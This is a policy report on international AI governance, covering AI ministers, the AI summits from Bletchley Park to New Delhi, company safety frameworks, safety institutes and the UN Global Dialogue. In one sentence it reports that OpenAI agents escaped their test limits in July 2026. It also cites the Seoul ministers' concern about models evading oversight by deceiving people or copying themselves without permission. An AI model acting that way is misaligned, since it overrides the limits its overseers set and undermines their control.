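AI ministers may have more influence before the signing than at it. Solomon's meeting of like-minded ministers took place three days before the launch. It is hard to tell from outside whether the meeting affected the call, but leaders have no time for this sort of work, which involves finding out who would accept which sentence.

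### Whether a dedicated minister is worth having

The best argument for the post is that an AI minister can act on agreements at home. After endorsing a text on model testing, a foreign minister moves on to other work, while an AI minister can instruct the testers and start on the legislation. The post also gives other governments and parliament a single contact. On 4 September 2026 a committee chair wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The committee could have written to the technology secretary under the old arrangement, so Britain has mainly gained a clearer point of contact rather than a new kind of accountability.

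A dedicated minister might also put some distance between AI policy and the industry ministry. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a Canadian campaign group, welcomed Solomon's appointment because he hoped it would reduce the influence of industry department officials, according to The Hill Times. But two months later Carney's government assigned that department to support Solomon, and its officials brief him.

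AI ministers don't always start the job with a background in AI, which weakens expertise as a reason to choose them as negotiators. Narayan had worked in technology investment, but Solomon came from journalism. A minister can learn the subject, and Al Olama has had the longest to do so.

The main objection is that all four ministers are mandated to promote the industry. The Emirates want to be prepared for AI, Kazakhstan wants to use it to modernise its economy, and Burnham wants it to "power a new industrial revolution". Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 promised thousands of jobs but gave few details on safety (Ha, *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, 2026). A month later, Solomon said that Ottawa was considering leading investment rounds in AI companies (Cole, *AI minister says Ottawa considering taking the lead on AI investment rounds*,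 2026). A government that owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in weak rules for that developer.

This objection isn't decisive. Canada is putting $150 million into the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, which Solomon cited as an example of leadership. A minister known to be friendly to the industry may also find it easier to persuade companies at home to accept a limit. The usual alternative, a digital or industry minister, has the same incentives and less time for AI.

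Low rank is a more practical problem. Tom Skinner, a former government adviser cited by Dods Political Intelligence, thinks Narayan could end up as a "first mate" rather than a captain. If a negotiation depends on money or access to data centres, a minister who controls neither has to keep checking with colleagues at home. Global Finance's *Canada* cites Adegboyega Ojo, a governance researcher at Carleton University, who similarly thought Solomon would need a broader role coordinating other ministries and the provinces.

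Turnover among AI ministers matters less than critics suggest. Britain had three between March 2023 and September 2025, but four foreign secretaries in the same period. Reorganising departments may do more harm than turnover. Burnham abolished the science and technology department in the reshuffle that promoted Narayan, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that this could lead to a loss of focus and expertise.

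An AI minister is more useful to an organiser after an agreement than during the talks. A country without one should not have to create the post to take part.

### What the four countries joined

The table shows which countries with human AI ministers joined each of five recent initiatives. For the two newest texts, it counts only the first signatories. The Paris Call is a declaration on AI safety and security (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, as did developers including OpenAI and Anthropic (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

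| Initiative | Canada | Kazakhstan | Emirates | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Signed | No | No | Signed |
| Pax Silica | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| WAICO | No | Signed | No | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signed | No | No | No |

Each of the four joined at least one initiative, but they show no other common pattern. Canada and Kazakhstan each joined three initiatives, and the Call for Control is the only one they both joined. Norway, which has no AI minister, joined four.

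The Call for Control looks like better evidence for having an AI minister, but we can't tell from it whether the minister made the difference. Three of the four countries with AI ministers were among the first signatories, compared with 17 of the other 189 UN members. If countries had signed at random, a gap this large would occur less than once in 250 tries. But a government that already cares about AI is more likely both to create the post and to sign declarations, and four cases are far too few to separate the minister's effect from that of wealth, ambition or a diplomatic friendship with Norway.

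The dates don't support the post's case either. Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention three months before Solomon's appointment, and both of Britain's signatures in the table came before Narayan's promotion. The result also depends on who counts as an AI minister. Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) includes France among the countries with a senior AI post. France was not on the first list for the Call for Control, so counting it lowers the score to three out of five.

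### Regional ministers who wrote plans

Ministers with other titles have already produced regional plans. In October 2023, Chile's science ministry, UNESCO and CAF, a Latin American development bank, brought ministers and senior officials from the region to Santiago. Their declaration set out principles for ethical AI and created a working group to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI for Latin America and the Caribbean. A second meeting, in Montevideo in October 2024, adopted a roadmap for 2024 and 2025 covering regulation, skills and jobs, the protection of vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure.

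The Latin American series of meetings has a modest record. It moved quickly from principles to a work programme, in a year, but neither declaration was binding, and at that point the region still had a working group rather than a council. Several governments have since worked on national AI strategies, but UNESCO was already helping many of them assess their readiness, so the meetings were only partly responsible.

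African governments did more of the planning before they created a council. Communications ministers endorsed a continental AI strategy in June 2024, and the African Union's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, approved it the following month. Under the strategy, 2025 and 2026 are for national strategies, institutions and fundraising, and the main projects start in 2028. Having the foreign ministers approve the strategy was sensible because it then became the policy of whole governments, not just of their communications ministries.

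The Africa AI Council followed at the Kigali summit in April 2025. The Smart Africa alliance leads the council, which is meant to coordinate work in areas such as computing power, data, skills and governance. The $60 billion African AI fund came from the same summit, and Guterres's warning about preliminary announcements probably applies to it. A council can coordinate projects, but it can't build data centres unless the money is paid in, and communications ministers rarely control sums that large.

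### Choosing a delegation

An organiser can't pick other governments' delegates. The invitation can, however, set out what the meeting will ask for and how senior a person would have to be to agree to it. A government can then choose its delegation in this order:

1. Establish whether the outcome could be a treaty. If so, the foreign ministry should be involved from the first draft. For a declaration, any minister will do, but the text should include a disclaimer if nobody means it to be binding.
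2. Go through the draft and write down which ministry controls each promise. An AI minister can often deliver on testing. Incident reports also need the cybersecurity agency and the bank regulator, a liability rule needs the justice ministry, and a limit on training involves trade, energy and defence. The finance ministry has to approve anything that costs money. Get these agreements in writing before anyone travels.
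3. Pick a leader who can reach the head of government by phone during the talks. An AI minister is a good choice for a meeting about testing or standards. A foreign minister is usually better if the text could restrict American or Chinese companies.
4. Include someone who has tested a model. A small country with no such person could share one with its neighbours, and a regional body could employ a few for all its members.
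5. Give the delegation written limits: what it can accept, what it must refuse, and what it has to refer home. Somebody at home needs to be awake to answer.
6. If there is a treaty to sign, have the president, prime minister or foreign minister sign the full powers well in advance. Check the treaty's exact title, and send a copy to whoever will hold the treaty, so that a mistake comes to light before the ceremony.
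7. Name the official who will carry out each promise, and set a date for a first report to parliament. The AI minister, if there is one, should usually take this on, even when somebody else has signed.

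## What the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi agreed and delivered

Over the four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, the number of countries endorsing the main text rose from 28 to 89, while the share of that text about risk and safety fell from roughly two-thirds to a tenth. Nearly everything the summits have delivered on safety came from the first two, and the scientific work has lasted better than the promises to act.

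### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park. Its aim, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely. The guest list was short and included China, over the objections of some British politicians. Twenty-eight countries and the EU attended, and all endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

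Besides China, nine of the countries were low- or middle-income: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. All 28 governments signed the same text, agreeing that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that the companies building them have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response.

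The Bletchley Declaration's main achievement was getting the United States and China to endorse the same description of the danger from AI, which no later summit in the series has done. But it required very little of either government. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and its only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024, which the signatories did.

The more practical talks, on who would test the models, took place on the second day among a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU and ten countries (the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore), together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. China, India, Brazil and the three African governments had endorsed the declaration the day before but did not take part in this session.

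Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testers before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Outside testing has become more common since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers, credits OpenAI with strong external testing.

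### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. A smaller group, the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley, issued the leaders' declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024). A larger group of ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer text the next day.

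The ministers' list of signatories was almost the same as Bletchley's. Brazil, China and Ireland were missing, and Mexico and New Zealand were new. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future and later signed in Paris.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the most specific text of the four. The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also wanted tests to take account of the world's cultures and languages, a request several governments without frontier AI have since made.

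In one paragraph, the ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify thresholds of severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. News reports overstated this plan. A typical headline, in Computer Weekly, was *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Setting a red line would have required somebody to draft a proposal, the 27 to agree on it, and each of them to have a way to enforce it.

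They didn't reach the first of these stages together. The OECD ran a public consultation on thresholds later in 2024, but neither the Paris statement of February 2025 nor the New Delhi declaration mentions them. The idea fell off the agenda when the host changed, though no host has announced that it is dead. Any promise that depends on the next meeting to take it up runs this risk.

Shared thresholds would have helped governments that can't test models themselves. Each company now defines its own. If 27 countries had agreed on how capable a model must be at, say, designing pathogens before it needs extra safeguards, a ministry in Manila could have asked any developer whether its model had passed that level.

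### The companies' safety commitments

The UK government announced on the first day of the Seoul summit that 16 companies from North America, Europe, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. An update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025 added four more, which MLex (2025) named as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. The 20 companies included three Chinese developers, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are among China's best, never joined.

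Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework by the Paris summit explaining what it would do if a model reached a threshold. The most demanding promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

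Several companies missed the deadline. A civil-society tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that six of the original 16 had fully met the commitments, four had met them partly and six had fallen short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies the following month. That fits the tracker's result, because the twelve include policies from Magic and Nvidia, which joined after the original 16.

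The number had not changed by the end of 2025. Six signatories on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list still had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices, so neither had really done what it promised. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks.

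Two of those six should have been easy to influence. Mistral is French, and France hosted the summit that served as the deadline. The Technology Innovation Institute is a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, and the Emirates will host a summit in 2028. Hosts have more influence over their own companies than over foreign ones, so an organiser could reasonably ask a prospective host to get its own developers to comply before invitations go out.

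It is hard to hold companies to the existing frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They thought the low scores might be natural in such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to judge whether the company had kept them.

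The promise to stop has fared worst. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for slower development and grades companies strictly, but this finding is based on changes to the companies' published policies.

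The companies justify the change by arguing that if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the dangerous model will still appear, perhaps from a less careful company. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a slowdown that bound everyone. By the institute's account, these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company can arrange that, so the pledge, which was supposed to work without governments, now depends on them.

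The commitments still had a lasting effect because lawmakers took up the idea. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. According to the Future of Life Institute, five developers published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Governments elsewhere can also read those frameworks, but they had no say in what the frameworks had to include.

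### Paris, February 2025

President Macron wanted the AI Action Summit to be a different kind of meeting. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) describes an optimistic programme about innovation, investment, the environment and access for all, with more than 1,000 participants. India co-hosted the summit. A working group on governance had met for seven months beforehand. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups.

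According to the official statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), participants came from over 100 countries, although they included companies, researchers and charities. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) mentions over 90 other countries. Both figures are more than three times the number of countries at Bletchley.

The first of the signatories' six priorities was making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. Safety appears in a list of seven qualities that AI should have, alongside openness and transparency. One short paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and notes the companies' commitments. It does not mention whether the companies had kept them, though the deadline had fallen the day before the signing. The only risks the signatories promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", meaning false or manipulated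 content.

The number of signatories to the statement is uncertain. The Canadian prime minister's office published a list of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while Climate Action reported 61 countries and the same two bodies. China signed, which surprised some observers. Six of the countries at Bletchley are not on the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement is separate from the Paris Call of November 2026.

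The American government gave no formal reason for refusing to sign, the Law Gazette noted, but Vice President JD Vance had set out the administration's general view in a speech that morning. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he told the other leaders, according to The Spectator's transcript. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Vance also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and attacked the cost of EU rules. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that many people attributed the refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. The people who had organised Bletchley thought the statement said too little about safety.

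Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, wrote that the British government agreed with much of the Paris declaration but did not sign it because it found that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign other Paris agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

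The British explanation looks weaker in hindsight because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less about global governance and a single vague section on security. The United States also endorsed that declaration. Britain may have had other reasons each time, but it made the same choice as the United States both times.

Most of the money announced around the Paris summit was for Europe. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it from the Emirates and a Canadian fund. The EU announced €200 billion, of which €150 billion was to come from companies. The offer of most use to poorer countries was Current AI, which the statement calls a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". It began with $400 million from France, charitable foundations and companies, less than half of one percent of Macron's figure for France. Governments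 including Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria backed it, and it hoped to reach $2.5 billion within five years.

The signed statement includes none of these sums, so signing it committed no one to pay and made no one responsible for tracking payments. The easiest promises to check were small. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, told the summit that on 10 April 2025 the agency would open an observatory on AI's electricity use, and it did.

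### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country, and India wanted to talk about spreading AI's benefits. Its slogan was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and its agenda had seven headings, called chakras. Heads of state and the leaders of the largest technology companies attended. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gives the headline figure for investment as $200 billion. Most of that was for India's own data centres and networks.

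Countries continued to sign the New Delhi Declaration after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organisations had signed by 21 February, and that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 three days later. Two of the 91 are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The other 89 are countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Nigeria and Türkiye were the only countries at Bletchley that had not signed.

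The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) asks almost nothing of anyone. It introduces a series of new schemes:

- a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources
- a collection of successful AI projects that other countries can copy
- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of testing tools and benchmarks
- a network of institutions that use AI in science
- a platform for exchanging experience on AI and social empowerment
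- principles and handbooks on retraining workers and on energy-efficient infrastructure

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about 870 words. Six times, governments "take note" of a scheme, which in diplomatic drafting means they acknowledge it exists without approving it. The declaration contains no deadline or sum of money, gives no government a task, and never uses the words "safety" or "risk".

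A government could endorse all this without changing anything, which helps to explain why the list is so long. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American government could still consistently endorse the declaration, and did, because the declaration doesn't create any global governance.

The shared schemes may still be useful. The Trusted AI Commons could save a small country from having to write its own tests, if someone maintains it. Several leading developers also promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Both would help governments that know little about how their own citizens use AI, but the promises are voluntary and come from some of the companies that have already loosened what they promised in Seoul.

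### From 28 countries to 89

The table compares the main text of each summit, using the ministers' statement for Seoul. It leaves out the EU and other organisations, and takes the African signatories in Paris from the Canadian list. The last column is a rough count of the words in paragraphs mainly about risk, safety or security.

| Summit | Countries taking part | Countries endorsing | African countries endorsing | United States | China | Text on risk, safety or security |
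|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | 28 | 3 | Yes | Yes | 67% |
| Seoul, 2024 | At least 28 | 27 | 3 | Yes | No | 50% |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 90 | 58 to 61 | 7 | No | Yes | 8% |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No figure in the text | 89 | 12 | Yes | Yes | 11% |

The share rose slightly in New Delhi, but the section is about secure and trustworthy products and recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". The Paris paragraph at least refers back to the agreements on frontier models.

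Only eighteen countries endorsed the main text at every summit, or nineteen counting New Zealand, which signed the Bletchley declaration late. Neither the United States nor China is among them. The eighteen include Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. An organiser who needs governments with a steady interest in the subject could start with them.

People who work on AI safety tend to think the summit series has declined. According to RUSI, they went to Paris expecting the hosts to respect the process that Bletchley had started, even if priorities shifted, and left unsure where to take it next. On this view, the hosts got more signatures by abandoning the summits' original purpose.

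The reply is that Bletchley was too small to speak for the world. Only three of Africa's 54 countries attended, none of them took part in the session on testing, and no one came from the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. A government that first hears of a rule when somebody asks it to comply has good reason to ask who wrote it. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, made a similar case in Paris when he called for "collective, global efforts" on standards, as Hallam reported. The wider meetings also put access to AI on the agenda, and the UN's consultation later confirmed that access was governments' first priority.

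The signatures give little support to the idea that the newcomers wanted safety taken out, which both arguments seem to rely on. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia endorsed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Mexico and the Philippines signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, half of which was about safety. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign the Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control in September 2026.

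The government in Washington did change between Seoul and Paris, as did the host. Macron wanted investment and India wanted wider access, and after January 2025 the United States would probably have refused to sign a text with strong language on safety. It didn't sign the Paris text even without such language, but it signed the New Delhi text, which contained nothing for it to object to.

This evidence has a weakness, because Britain chose whom to invite and presumably chose governments it expected to agree. It did not ask the other 160 or so to sign the Bletchley text, and some might have refused a declaration about catastrophic risk that offered them nothing in return. No summit has yet tested this by combining strong language on safety, a specific offer of help and an open invitation, so blaming the guest list for the weaker texts is mostly guesswork.

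### The safety report and the network of institutes

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, as the ministers had asked. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out before the New Delhi summit. The report is the only product of the summits that has met every deadline so far.

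Its advisory panel is also fairly broad, with members nominated for the first full edition by 30 countries, the 28 from Bletchley plus Mexico and New Zealand. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines therefore had someone who could comment on drafts, and so did China. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Both editions describe evidence and leave policy to governments, which makes them easier to agree on. The 2026 edition draws on the safety frameworks of companies such as Amazon and South Korea's Naver, so ministries can also use it to follow what came of the Seoul commitments.

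The other lasting product is the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks. It grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration from the same ten countries and the EU. The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

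Kenya was the only founding member from outside the rich world. That is a narrow membership for a body whose methods other countries may adopt, but some of its work matters to them. In an exercise led by Singapore, members tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Joint tests like this let a country with two or three specialists learn, at little expense, how the larger institutes work.

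The network has also followed the trend away from the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, and in December the network renamed itself after "measurement, evaluation and science". The technical work continued under the new names. The new names may be why the work survived a change of government in Washington, since officials could defend testing as a matter of security or good engineering. The work also needed no new treaty or law and very little money.

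### Military AI, where endorsements fell

A separate series of meetings deals with military AI, which the four summits mostly did not address. The Dutch and South Korean governments started it in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to use military AI responsibly. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the more than 90 countries present endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which included keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a list of 20 principles. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

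Endorsements of the military texts fell while those of the civilian summits rose. The military texts became more specific from one meeting to the next and the civilian ones less specific, as the trade-off between depth and breadth would predict. The comparison doesn't isolate that trade-off, though, because relations between the United States and its European allies were poor by early 2026, which could have reduced the number of signatures on the A Coruña text regardless of its content.

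Organisers can learn more from a fall in endorsements than from a rise. After A Coruña, they know which 35 governments will accept fairly detailed principles, and they can ask the other 50 which principles they object to. The list of New Delhi endorsers doesn't help organisers in this way, because the declaration contained nothing to refuse.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets two priorities, using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the programme. At CERN, many countries share equipment that none could easily afford alone, and several governments are asking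 for something similar in AI.

Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, said in July that participation by developing countries would be one of the main questions at the Geneva summit and that AI governance must work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss have left the details open but plan preparatory events and consultations for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. An organiser who wants the thresholds from Seoul back on the agenda will have a better chance at those events and consultations than at the summit itself.

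The summits are getting further apart. The first three gaps were six, nine and twelve months, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). Developers will release several generations of models between summits, so any promise put off until the next one will be about systems they have already replaced.

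## Taking the matter to the United Nations

The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds dropped off the agenda once another country hosted the summit. The United Nations offers some protection against this, because a General Assembly resolution can fix the topics in advance and UN staff keep working between meetings. But UN talks are slow, the texts they produce are weak, and the UN has almost no power over the companies that build frontier AI.

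### What the UN adds and what it costs

The host of a summit decides whom to invite, whereas all 193 UN members have a seat in the General Assembly, so none can later complain that it wasn't consulted. Camelli and de Mooij see this inclusiveness as the UN's main advantage, though they accept that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards.

A resolution also gives a process a mandate and a staff. The resolution behind the UN's AI talks lists seven topics, including safety, so a host can't drop one it dislikes. Two UN agencies, the ITU and UNESCO, ran the secretariat for the first meeting in July 2026. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which opened in January 2025, will take over for the second.

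The Assembly prefers to agree on subjects like AI by consensus, which gives a determined minority a lot of influence over the wording. Reaching consensus can also take years. The UN's cybercrime convention took five, from a resolution in December 2019 to adoption in December 2024, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Assembly can instead adopt a treaty by vote, though this can't make any state join. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

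Companies are not UN members, and Assembly resolutions only make recommendations to governments. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, gave reporters an example of how governments can act faster, without waiting for all 193 members to agree, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. When people used the chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, India said the app could not operate there with that feature, and the company soon disabled the feature. Other governments had also objected, so India was not solely responsible for the change.

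### From two resolutions to a dialogue

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 countries sponsored the text. It encouraged governments to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, which more than 140 countries sponsored. That resolution urged richer countries to help poorer ones and called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase that China can use against American export controls.

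Both resolutions passed without a vote, and each of the two powers supported the other's text. Agreement was easier because the resolutions were non-binding and did not cover military AI.

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. A year later Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance". Its main practical result for AI was a commitment to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, which the UN's High-level Advisory Body had just recommended. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on the details. According to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

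The first dialogue opened 21 months after the compact. The scientific panel estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, as Tanner and colleagues report. At that rate, it would have grown between eight and forty times over those 21 months. Still, the UN had moved quickly by its own standards. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, pointed out that the internet had been reaching homes for about a decade before the UN held a comparable meeting.

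### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. Global Network Initiative saw the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to shift influence away from the usual Western nations. But neither country is neutral between the American and Chinese programmes. El Salvador had joined the American-led Pax Silica less than two weeks before the meeting, and Estonia belongs to it because the EU signed.

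Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In his closing speech, Tammsaar gave higher figures, nearly 170 countries and 4,200 people, but he was counting registrations. By the lower count, about 30 UN members sent no delegation.

Guterres reportedly said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI. Taken literally, that number is too high, because 89 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by late February, leaving only about 104 other UN members that could have been new to the subject. The figure may refer to formal talks on governance. Many of the delegations were surely new to those, since earlier initiatives had left out 118 countries.

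The format left no room for bargaining. Ministers had three minutes each, while heads of state and speakers for groups of countries had five. The organisers switched off the microphone when the time ran out. If all 163 delegations had used three minutes, the statements alone would have taken more than eight hours. In January, Camelli and de Mooij had warned against two days of scripted national statements. The government sessions consisted largely of such statements, although the organisers also held four thematic discussions, on opportunities, the AI divide, safety and human rights.

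The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, while Estonia, Georgia and Libya sent their presidents. Strickland argued that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She offered to share American technology with partner countries but did not propose anything for the UN to do.

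Roberto Viola, a European Commission official, said on behalf of the EU that under its AI law it intervenes only when a risk is too high. He offered to share that experience and learn from others. He asked governments to commit to the principle that AI must benefit all humanity. This was a modest request from a bloc with a binding AI law, which he didn't ask anyone to copy.

China's industry minister said his country had consistently supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He stressed that every country has an equal right to develop AI and promoted Chinese open-source models as a way to cut costs. He also invited delegates to Shanghai, where China gathered the first signatures for WAICO ten days later.

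Developing countries spoke mostly about development. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for permanent capacity-building and money to pay for it. Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Zambia spoke for a group it leads with China, made up of countries interested in capacity-building. The group urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that break international law, presumably with American restrictions in mind, but it also called for countries to share risk-assessment tools and data from safety tests.

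Some small countries wanted stricter rules than the EU or the frontier powers had asked for. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and called for rules that people can audit and enforce across borders. Luxembourg's prime minister said governments should be ready to make binding international rules where voluntary ones fall short. Bahrain's minister said the country was exploring a study for a global AI treaty. Cambodia wanted regulators to share what they learn from incidents. These speeches suggest that governments without frontier AI care about more than catching up, although it is easier to favour strict rules when they will mostly bind other countries' companies.

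### What the dialogue produced

The General Assembly had asked for a summary by the co-chairs, which they could write without negotiating each line. They found four areas of convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits, and closing them takes sustained investment.
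- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

Almost any government could accept this list. It doesn't mention testing frontier models, though Guterres had opened the meeting by asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify their risks. None of its four areas contains a ban. Civil society groups had wanted the summary to include red lines, such as bans on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

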